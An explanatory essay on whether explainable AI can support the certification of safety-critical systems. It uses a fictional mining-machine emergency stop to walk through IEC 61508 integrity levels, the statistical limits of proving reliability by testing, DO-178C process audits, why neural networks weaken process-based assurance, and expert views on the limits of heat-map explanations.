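# Can explainable AI support the certification of safe AI systems?

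## What does certification check, and who does the checking?

In certification, an independent body confirms that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It matters most where a failure can kill, as in aircraft, medical devices, railway signals and heavy machines. For complex software in such systems, certifiers have long relied largely on checking how the developers worked, because tests alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Engineers now want to use machine-learned models in these systems, but nobody writes out line by line how such a model should behave. Explainable AI (XAI) methods, which give people information about how a model produces its outputs, are one proposed remedy. Whether they can help depends on what certifiers check now and what they would have to check for learned models.

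ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that sets the official vocabulary, defines certification as third-party attestation. This means that a body independent of the provider, and with no user's interest in the object, issues a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. A manufacturer's statement of this kind about its own product is only a "declaration". The statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. Certifiers repeat their checks at intervals and can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

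A buyer learns different things from a certificate depending on whether it covers a product, a process or a management system. A product certificate covers the product itself. A process certificate covers how a developer specifies, builds, tests and maintains a type of product. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself in general, for example its quality management under ISO 9001, and a company can hold one even if no certifier has ever looked at its individual products. Not all sources use the labels this way, and the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification* counts services and processes under product certification.

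The French testing laboratory LNE distinguishes between certifying an AI product and certifying the process used to develop it. Delaborde's *AI Processes Certification* describes a voluntary LNE scheme in which auditors examine how a developer designs, develops, evaluates and maintains machine-learned functions. They review the application, audit on site, return after 12 and 24 months, and recertify every three years. The certificate is "not meant to certify the AI product itself", but LNE presents it as a guarantee of correct design, which is a strong claim to base on an audit of procedures. Delaborde is cautious about product certification because sectors differ, testing costs money, and test methods have limits.

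Evidence can likewise concern the process or the product. Process evidence records who specified, built, reviewed and changed a system, and how they did it. Product evidence is what testing, analysis, proof or use in service shows about the finished system. A product certificate can be based on both.

The manufacturer produces most of this evidence. Standards bodies write the requirements but do not issue certificates; ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a public guide, refers anyone who wants one to an external certification body. The independent assessor compares the manufacturer's evidence with the standard, and an accreditation body may attest to the assessor's competence. The regulator enforces the law and need not accept the assessor's conclusion.

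Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took part in the meetings behind the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors of safety software. But according to a footnote in the guide, HSE does not formally endorse it, and HSE inspectors may take other factors into account. Regulators differ in what they ask for. Sammarco, in *Addressing the Safety of Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (2002), reported that the US mine safety regulator had no formal rules for the safety of programmable mining equipment and had adopted federal guidance for voluntary use. The New South Wales regulator announced that it would expect all new equipment of this kind to conform to the same guidance. A certifier can also be a regulator, since ISO/IEC's requirements for certification bodies (2012) allow for government certifiers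 with regulatory authority.

### An emergency stop, from hazard to audit

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and several industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars. The standard is built around safety functions, which are actions that bring a machine to a safe state or keep it there. According to an overview of the standard (IEC, 2022), the hazard analysis determines what each function has to do, and the risk assessment determines how dependably it has to do it. Removing the hazard through safer design takes priority over both requirements, according to the basic guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004).

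In *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, written for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, Sammarco (2006) works through one safety function, the emergency stop on a fictional underground coal-cutting machine. The example uses a 1998 draft of the standard and ends before the detailed software design.

Acme's engineers first look for ways the machine could hurt someone. They go through checklists and hold a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guide words to one element of the design. For the data line that controls the tracks, the team uses "no" to consider a machine that is driving forward and receives no data to stop it, and "reverse" to consider a machine that drives the wrong way. The engineers then use a fault tree to trace loss of control over the tracks back to seven events that could cause it, such as a failed switch.

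The next step is to assess the risk. The machine could crush a miner, so the severity is "catastrophic". Accident data for similar machines suggest an event about every two years, so the frequency is "probable". In Acme's risk matrix, that combination gives safety integrity level 3, or SIL 3. The SIL is IEC 61508's form of an assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be. Other sectors have their own scales. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* mentions levels A to D for cars, and IFA (2017), a German guide to machine controls, explains Performance Levels a to e. Sammarco calls the matrix a tool for subjective assessment and treats the limit of acceptable risk as largely a management decision, so the resulting level is less precise than it may appear.

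The SIL then governs much of what follows. It sets a target for how rarely the function may fail when someone needs it. In the guide from the 61508 Association it also governs the rigour of the software methods and the independence of the assessor:

| SIL | Permitted failures, for a function seldom called on | Minimum rigour | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | R1 | Separate person |
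| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | R1 | Separate person or department, depending on the case |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | R2 where available | Separate department or organisation, depending on the case |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Highest available | Separate organisation |

R1 covers methods with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as black-box testing that relies on judgement. R2 adds objective criteria, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests exercised. R3 means systematic reasoning that a property holds, as in a formal proof. The scale is informal advice. A company may use one of its own units as the "separate organisation" in the last column if that unit has its own management and resources, so compliance with IEC 61508 does not always involve a third party.

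Acme now writes down its requirements. A single push on a large red button must stop all movement, nothing may reset automatically, and someone must test the function by hand at least once a year. The design has two independent layers. In the manual layer, the button is part of a dedicated circuit that trips the main circuit breaker. This layer would not be enough alone. In *Programmable electronic and hardwired emergency shutdown systems*, Sammarco (2007) concluded that a stop that depends on a person pressing it can reach only SIL 1, whatever the technology. Acme therefore adds an automatic layer, in which an industrial computer measures the current in the track motors, compares it with what the operator has asked for, and cuts the power if the motors are running when they should be off.

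The paper trail matters most for the automatic layer's software. One requirement is a check that the state of the motors matches the operator's command. In the preliminary design, a module called "monitor output" performs this check. Under Acme's development plan, a programmer codes each module in a restricted set of instructions, chosen to keep out risky constructs. Testers try the module alone, then with other modules, then with the hardware, and finally validate the finished software against the safety requirements. An assessor can trace a sentence in the requirements to a few lines of code, and those lines to a test result.

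All of this belongs in the safety file, Sammarco's term for what is more generally called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The X11's file holds the hazard analyses and risk matrix, the requirements, the safety and development plans, the hardware and software designs, failure data for each component and a certificate for the bought-in computer. The claim of SIL 3 covers only this stop on this model, and only if the owner maintains and tests it as the manual prescribes.

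The assessor starts reading before the project ends. The first assessment stage in the 61508 Association's *FSA Guidance Document* (2019) covers the hazard and risk assessment, the choice of SIL and the safety requirements. Acme's file would support a preliminary assessment. Sammarco writes that a complete one needs the full software design and the test results, which the assessor would get from Acme's own records of its module, integration and validation tests. One page of the existing file should already concern an assessor, because it shows that Acme uses the same computer to drive the machine and to stop it. Sammarco describes this as possible but generally not recommended. An assessor would find the problem by reading the design, since it might never cause a test to fail.

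### Random and systematic faults

IEC 61508 treats hardware that wears out quite differently from mistakes in a design. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation and happen at unpredictable moments, but at rates that engineers can estimate. For a single component with no backup, Sammarco gives the average probability of failure on demand as

PFD = ½ × λ × T

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that no automatic diagnosis detects and T is the time between manual tests. The half is there because a hidden failure will on average have been present for half the interval. One of the X11's circuit breakers has 120 such failures per billion hours. With one test a year (8,760 hours) the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in roughly 1,900 demands, inside the SIL 3 band. A weekly test would bring it down to about 1 × 10⁻⁵. For components in series the engineer adds up the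 probabilities and compares the total with the target.

A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification or design and recurs whenever its triggering conditions occur. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, these conditions might be a particular combination of inputs or something in the environment. Sammarco's 2002 paper describes a case from a real mine, where a firmware change made the drive signal to a set of motor valves pulse on and off. This opened a window of 100 microseconds in which the controller would ignore an emergency stop command. A new controller with the same firmware would have had the same fault. The fault has no wear rate to look up, and a test would expose it only if the command arrived during that window.

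The standard therefore calls for reviews, restricted programming languages, coverage criteria and change control for software, with stricter methods at higher SILs. A SIL 3 label on software mainly indicates how rigorously it was developed, and nobody has measured whether the software fails less than once in a thousand demands.

Systematic faults include more than coding errors. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents that traced the primary cause to the specification in 44 per cent of cases, to design and implementation in 15 per cent, and to changes after commissioning in 20 per cent. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery. In mining, Sammarco found that few mishaps came from software errors and that faulty solenoid valves were the leading factor. Both findings are reasons for an assessor to spend time on the requirements and change records as well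 as the code.

### When the behaviour comes from data

Suppose Acme adds a camera and a neural network that stops the X11 whenever a person stands too close. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs labelled pictures through the formula and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. No engineer writes a rule for what a miner looks like, so the network relies on patterns learned from the pictures. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) attributes the "black-box" problem to this reliance. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues) uses the same term for models that nobody can understand by looking at their weights.

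Acme can still give the camera and the wiring failure rates. The network's errors are systematic faults, because a fixed network does not wear out and will normally give the same wrong answer whenever it sees the same picture. Acme therefore has to address them through the methods. It can still analyse hazards, assign a SIL, control changes and run tests, but it can no longer trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. There is no "recognise a miner" module to review, and the same program code can run a network that recognises miners well or one that recognises them badly.

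The training data are, in effect, part of the specification. If every miner in the training pictures wears an orange vest, the network may learn to look for the vest. Fresz and colleagues point out that the usual validation methods offer little help in judging large datasets, because conventional software does not typically need them to work. LNE's auditors ask about data, including how representative they are, how good the labels are and whether the test data are independent. Denzel and colleagues add the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work, such as a range of lighting. Their certification scheme has grown to more than 230 objectives and about 250 means of compliance. They also warn that researchers often test the technical methods on idealised data, so there is little evidence of how well the methods suit real systems.

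The effects of changes are also harder to contain. If Acme corrects one module of its old stop software, the code in the other modules stays the same, so an engineer can work out what to retest. Retraining a model, however, can alter every weight at once. Some models also keep learning in service, and Fresz and colleagues note that these may develop harmful behaviour that was absent at the initial certification. Freezing the model prevents this until somebody retrains it.

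Explainable AI might once again give the assessor something to read. The most common methods, feature attributions, score how much each input feature contributed to one output. For the X11's camera, the result would be a heat map over the picture, which an engineer could use to judge whether the miner or the lamp behind him seems to have triggered the stop.

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a given picture of a miner, the property might be that no change in brightness up to some limit makes the network fail to detect him. Such proof is at the top of IEC 61508's scale of rigour, but Fresz and colleagues report that the computational complexity of neural networks often makes these methods difficult to use in real applications.

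## Why do certifiers audit the development process instead of relying on tests?

Nobody has measured whether Acme's stop software fails less than once in a thousand demands, but a test rig could do so in a few weeks. About 3,000 realistic demands in a row without a failure would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. Other systems have far stricter targets. The most commonly quoted target, from civil aviation, is less than one "catastrophic failure condition" in a billion hours of operation (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

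### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at unpredictable moments, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−λt)

A tester who wants to show that the rate is below λ has to argue backwards. If the true rate were λ or worse, t hours without a failure would have a probability of at most exp(−λt). Once t is long enough to bring that probability down to 5 per cent, a tester who has seen no failure can rule out the bad rates with 95 per cent confidence. Setting exp(−λt) = 0.05 gives

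t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, t is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. More copies on test divide the time, but not by enough:

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
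| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

These times assume that no failures occur during testing. A single failure raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. If the engineers then correct the fault, they have a different program, and strictly speaking the test time starts again from zero.

Software can have a failure rate even though its faults are systematic. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. Even if the program is perfectly predictable, its inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, and occasionally one triggers a fault. If each input has a probability p of triggering a fault and K inputs arrive per hour, the failures follow the formula above with λ = Kp.

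Butler and Finelli chose a somewhat stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing, and the first failure among 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They note that these systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a record of perfect running says about the future. Take an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

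t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, a system has an even chance of surviving a thousand more. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of observation without failure. Littlewood and Strigini admit that one can dispute how to model ignorance, but a different model would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An observer can also start with some confidence in the system. In their example, somebody who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but is prepared to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that the system meets that requirement before the test begins.

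### Can engineers shorten the test?

Testers could save time by running the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that this would work for a system that receives very few inputs. If one input arrives per day and the testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months instead of a million years. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so its tests can't be sped up much. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own paper, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The remaining doubt is about the test equipment, because a longer run will not reveal what the simulator leaves out or mistakes made by the program that judges the outputs.

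Engineers could also extrapolate from debugging. Software fails less often as they remove bugs, and a "reliability growth model" projects that trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

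Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early in testing, while those that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini saw this pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

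Engineers could also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli estimate that, at one execution per second, the system's probability of failure would be roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are not independent, the probability for the same three programs could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

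Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and rejected, at the 99 per cent level, the assumption that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's version fail is more likely to make another's fail too. Measuring how often versions fail together doesn't solve the problem, because joint failures are so rare that measuring them would take as long as testing the whole system.

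### What confidence before the test is worth

Cars have a less demanding safety target than aircraft, but showing through test driving that they meet it can still take impractically long. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

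Bayesian statisticians reply that nobody would put a car on the road without some reason to trust it, and that such reasons should count. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include them without inventing a complete prior distribution, which would give a probability for every possible failure rate. The assessor states only a limited belief, for example 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its design goal of being a hundred times safer than a human driver. The method then searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

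In the worst case for a test without deaths, the car either just meets its goal or is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver. If the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its goal, the odds that it is more dangerous are 1 to 9. Reaching 95 per cent confidence means lowering those odds to 1 to 19, so the test has to roughly halve them, which takes 69 million miles without a death. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1, and the test has to cut them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor with little prior confidence therefore needs more driving than Kalra and Paddock asked for, while a very confident one needs a quarter of their distance.

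This reduction in required miles is easily lost. Suppose one person dies and the company wants to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. The pessimistic method then requires about 3.9 billion miles, while a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior requires 1.15 billion. Changing the software also adds to the miles required. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a new version is no worse than one that has already driven 69 million miles, the new version must drive another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it must drive 170 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses the same statistical method and therefore requires that the tested software be the version in the claim.

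The quality of the driving records matters as well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can either allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by stopping the car unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records that it failed but not how, an assessor may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. Even a detailed log leaves some uncertainty, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. Reconstructing what would have happened otherwise depends on a model.

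None of this refutes Kalra and Paddock, who assumed that the miles were the only evidence. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, as saying that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is right on that assumption. The Bayesian reply, however, needs evidence to support the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could come from careful development and verification, especially of simple backup systems, and from how similar systems have performed, so much of it would be evidence about the development process.

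A developer's track record alone cannot justify much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. An observer with no other knowledge should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes and reaches 99 per cent only after 98 successes. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the projects are alike and that somebody has established that each earlier product reached the required reliability.

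### What an avionics auditor checks

The aviation industry decided long ago not to set a numerical target for the probability of remaining software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason given in its guidance, DO-178. The drafters had looked at techniques for estimating this probability and concluded that none gave results they could trust to the necessary level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the current edition, DO-178C (2011), as a process-oriented framework that defines objectives, activities and the records a developer must produce, without dictating a particular way of working.

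The number of objectives depends on the assurance level, which depends on the worst effect a software failure could have. *DesCert* (2022) sets out the severity categories, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for levels A to D. The last column shows the required structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have to exercise.

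| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision comes out both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement runs at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect | 0 | None |

According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the manufacturer or its supplier produces the evidence, accredited evaluators check it at four stages of development, and the aviation authority oversees the evaluators. The industry calls these evaluators designated engineering representatives. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but that count understates the extra rigour. Much of it comes from independence, which means that someone other than the author must verify the work. The stricter levels require this for more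 of the objectives.

Traceability connects the records, as in Acme's safety file. An auditor can also trace a piece of code back to find which requirement it serves. Code that serves none may do something nobody has thought about. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also evaluate how the software behaves when equipment fails, sensor data degrade or inputs are invalid.

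Structural coverage is a check on the tests themselves. For example, a line of code might release an aircraft's ground spoilers, the panels that destroy lift after landing, if the pilot has armed them and the wheels either carry weight or are spinning. In the first test, the spoilers are armed and the wheels carry weight but are not spinning. The second test differs only in that the spoilers are not armed. These two tests run the line and make the decision come out both ways, so they satisfy level B. But the wheels don't spin in either test, so code that left out the spin condition would also pass. Level A requires two more tests, for a total of four out of eight possible combinations, and one of them would catch the omission because it has spinning wheels and no weight.

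Auditors do review many tests. These show that the code meets the requirements and that the testers were thorough, but nobody converts the results into failures per hour. The tests also don't show that the requirements are right. A mistaken requirement can be traced perfectly to code and tests, and HSE's study of control-system incidents attributed more of them to the specification than to any other phase.

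### Does a good process produce reliable software?

Littlewood and Strigini criticized this arrangement in 1993. As they paraphrased it, aviation required a very low failure probability but could not prove it, and so adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They thought guidelines for good practice fell far short of providing the assurance needed. In *Design for Validation*, an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority concedes that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had nonetheless certified.

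Later critics asked for evidence that the prescribed methods work. Standards recommend techniques for each integrity level on the premise that these will deliver the corresponding reliability, but John McDermid found little support for that premise in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001). The US National Research Council reached a similar view in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) and wanted developers to make explicit claims about the finished system and defend them with evidence. The coverage rule for level A, for example, is extremely expensive to meet, and the critics could not point to any studies that had substantiated its benefits.

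By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still saw little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the odds of success. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what they could claim about a product after following the practices for a given SIL. Nobody was collecting even basic statistics, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They blamed this partly on certification schemes that reward compliance and give companies little reason to learn. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that when reliability can be quantified, which is not always possible, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

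Defenders of the status quo used the same mathematics to argue that if nobody can demonstrate one failure in a billion hours, aviation was right not to ask for a demonstration. Others reject probabilities for design faults and want better practices without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini answered that neither camp can establish which practices are better without estimating how often each would lead to accidents. If the calculation shows only limited reason for confidence in a new aircraft, they count that as a benefit of doing it. I think their argument is stronger, but the certifier still has to make a decision without a number to base it on.

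John Rushby had worked on aircraft certification for years, and he joined Littlewood and Strigini in trying to explain why the audits might work after all. Rushby and colleagues start from the fact that reviews and traces say nothing direct about failure rates. What they can support is the belief that the software has no serious fault at all. Let p be the probability that this is true, and let q be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of getting through n flights without a failure is then

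p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays constant. If an audit justifies a p of 0.99, it also justifies a claim that no feasible test could support, namely that the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving the whole life of the fleet, however many flights that involves.

The software still has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and about a thousand test flights provide little evidence about the 100 million to a billion flights that a successful type may make. Rushby and colleagues reply that certifiers do not need confidence in all those flights on the first day, only in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. This account of aviation certification is plausible, but in 2014 it was still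 a hypothesis. Rushby and colleagues proposed to ask certifiers what values of p they would assign, and to compare the answers with how systems had performed in service.

The defenders' best argument is the service record, but it is easy to overstate. Rushby and colleagues mention that the A320 series had made over 62 million flights. Even if none of those flights had a catastrophic software failure, the 3/λ rule would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 20 million flights. At two hours per flight, that limit is still about 25 times a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The record also covers a series of aircraft rather than a single unchanging program, and it does not show which of the 71 objectives helped prevent failures.

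Some industries avoid the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers had to achieve the remaining safety by other means, such as a separate protection system. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test demands without a failure, which is feasible.

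Other regulators have moved towards safety cases. The British Ministry of Defence simplified its software standards and asked contractors to justify the reliability of the particular system they delivered, using methods they chose. For automated vehicles, Salako and Muhammad describe the American standard UL 4600 as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind a safety claim. They also describe Assurance 2.0, in which developers explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons why an argument might be wrong. A safety case makes unsupported claims easier to spot, but it does not supply the missing evidence. A developer who claims "one failure in a billion hours" would still need the same 342,000 years of testing to support that claim by tests alone.

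### What learning breaks

Ordinary software testing depends on two assumptions that engineers seldom write down. Fresz and colleagues interviewed an expert who named them as the uniformity hypothesis and the competent programmer hypothesis. They trace the hypotheses to publications from 1969 and 1978.

The uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that one test can stand for a whole class of similar inputs. A tester who has tried Acme's automatic stop with 20 amps of unexpected current in the track motors can justify skipping the test at 30 amps by reading the code and seeing that both values take the same path. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software lacks the continuity of a physical structure, where surviving a heavy load is good evidence that the structure will survive a lighter one. A program could treat 27 amps as a special case for no good reason, but a reviewer would see the line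 that does so.

Acme's miner-detecting network has no such line. The tester may sort the pictures into classes such as "kneeling miner, poor light", but the network need not treat all the pictures in a class alike. It may detect a miner in one picture and miss him in another that looks almost the same to a person. Structural coverage doesn't help either, because the program that runs a network consists mostly of the same few multiplications and additions in a loop. Running it on a handful of pictures can execute every statement and take every decision both ways, so Acme could meet the coverage rule for level A and learn almost nothing about which miners the network can detect.

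According to the competent programmer hypothesis, a skilled programmer's mistakes are not arbitrary. Safety-critical software will have faults, but a competent programmer can avoid faults that make a program behave almost at random, such as writing data to the wrong part of memory. Much of a process audit makes sense only on this assumption. Restricted programming languages rule out these errors, and reviewers look for the mistakes programmers tend to make, such as a forgotten condition or a wrong unit. Acme's programmers may be excellent, and their training program may be free of faults, but they did not write the rule the model uses to tell a miner from a shadow. Fresz and colleagues note that a complex model's errors may appear random, so a reviewer does not know what kind of mistake to look for.

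Statistical testing can still be used for a neural network. The 3/λ rule does not depend on how the system works internally, so it applies to a network as well as to hand-written code, provided that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the system will meet. If Acme collects 3,000 independent and representative encounters with miners and the network detects every one, it can claim a miss rate below one in a thousand. Independence and representativeness are hard to achieve, however. A thousand frames from one video of one miner count for little more than a single encounter, and encounters from a dry mine may not represent a wet one. Each retraining also produces a new version, which requires the kind of extra testing that Zhao and colleagues calculated for cars.

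When targets were too strict to verify by testing, certifiers relied on evidence about the development process, and learned models weaken this part of the case most. A new way of developing software has no track record, and with no past projects to count, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the first one only an even chance of success. EASA, the European aviation regulator, is trying to define a sound process with its "learning assurance", but that process has no history of results either. Rushby's argument also fails, because it needs a real chance, p, that the software has no serious fault. For a network that has already missed miners in its test pictures, p is zero. The probability of getting through n encounters without a miss is then (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance of a miss in each encounter. If the network misses one miner in 10,000, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through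 10,000 encounters without a miss.

The system may still detect a miner it misses in one picture, because the camera takes many pictures per second and a second sensor may detect what the camera missed. But extra pictures and sensors help less the more often their errors coincide, which is the same problem that defeated the voting programs. A miner who is hard to recognise in one frame because he is crouching behind a cable reel will probably be hard to recognise in the next.

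Zhao and colleagues think machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important where it is least able to help. They propose putting a simple, conventional safety system around the learned one and basing most of the prior confidence on that system. Acme could add a scanner that stops the X11 whenever anything comes within two metres. Engineers know how to specify, review and test such a scanner. But it would also stop the machine for every falling lump of coal, and Acme bought the network to tell coal from people.

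## What do developers and certifiers expect of explainable AI?

An assessor approving Acme's network needs evidence about how well it tells coal from people. In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025) conclude that assessors will rely mainly on evidence about how developers built such a system. They think explanation methods and formal verification can help engineers make AI safer but will not solve the problems of certification. They draw this conclusion from two German studies in which they took part. In one, Fresz and colleagues interviewed experts on explainable AI and certification. In the other, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) worked with companies on a way to document AI systems.

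### What fifteen experts said

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, whom they found through their own professional networks. They drew themes from the answers instead of fixing categories in advance. The interviews can show which arguments experts find important, but the sample is too small and too dependent on the researchers' contacts to show how common a view is among certifiers.

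The experts found XAI useful in development. Engineers can use it to find biases and errors in a model, such as a miner detector's reliance on orange vests. Explanations also helped experts communicate with one another. For example, a heat map gives a machine-learning engineer and a mining engineer the same picture to discuss. The methods sometimes failed when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex, because an engineer who doesn't know what a good model should rely on can hardly judge whether an explanation looks right.

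But the experts did not think XAI could show whether a model is safe to use. Heat maps can reveal a fault in Acme's network, such as relying on the vest instead of the miner. Even if they show that the network relies on the miner in all 200 pictures the engineers tried, it could still rely on the vest in other pictures. Certification relies on comprehensive and correct information about a system, according to Fresz and colleagues, whereas a feature attribution covers only one output at a time.

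Nearly all of the experts also doubted that anyone can measure explainability. An assessor needs a criterion she can check, such as test coverage. If a standard required an "explainable" network, she would have no agreed way to tell whether Acme's network passed. Brajovic and colleagues had already noted that researchers have proposed many metrics and tests for explanations, but none has become common practice. The experts also lacked guidance on when to use which method, and they saw the growing complexity of systems such as large language models as a further obstacle.

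The experts disagreed about how much XAI could still contribute. Some expected it to play only a minor role in certification, while others saw an explanation as one piece of evidence among several. Fresz and colleagues list the expected impact as low for three experts, low to medium for three, medium for eight and medium to high for one. Their abstract calls the expected impact "limited", which is fair because nobody expected a high impact, but nine of the fifteen expected at least a medium one.

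The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. A safety case always consists of many pieces of evidence, none of which is sufficient alone. The important question is whether evidence of unknown accuracy adds anything to the case.

### Evidence that assessors assume to be correct

Two of the fifteen experts pointed out that assessors assume a manufacturer's evidence is correct when they compare it with a standard. This may be the most important point in the study.

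For ordinary evidence, the assumption is mainly that people were honest and careful. If Acme's failure rate for a circuit breaker were wrong because somebody lied or misread a table, a second engineer could find the error by checking the failure data. But a heat map might not describe what the network computes even if Acme's engineers chose a respected method, ran it correctly and submitted the result unaltered.

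An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes how the model reached its decision. Many popular methods are "post hoc", meaning they explain a finished model, usually by approximating it with something simpler. Brajovic and colleagues warn that most of these methods offer no formal guarantees, so an explanation may not match the model's decision in every case. Experimenters have also produced explanations that mislead their readers.

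A standard could require Acme to submit heat maps for 500 test pictures, but even if Acme complied, the assessor would not know whether the maps were right. The standard could also require proof that the maps are faithful, but nearly all of the experts doubted that faithfulness can be measured. A more modest use of heat maps is to help decide what to test. If a map suggests that the network relies on the lamp behind the miner, Acme can cover the lamp and see whether the network still detects him. The assessor can then rely on the test result, so it matters less whether the map was faithful.

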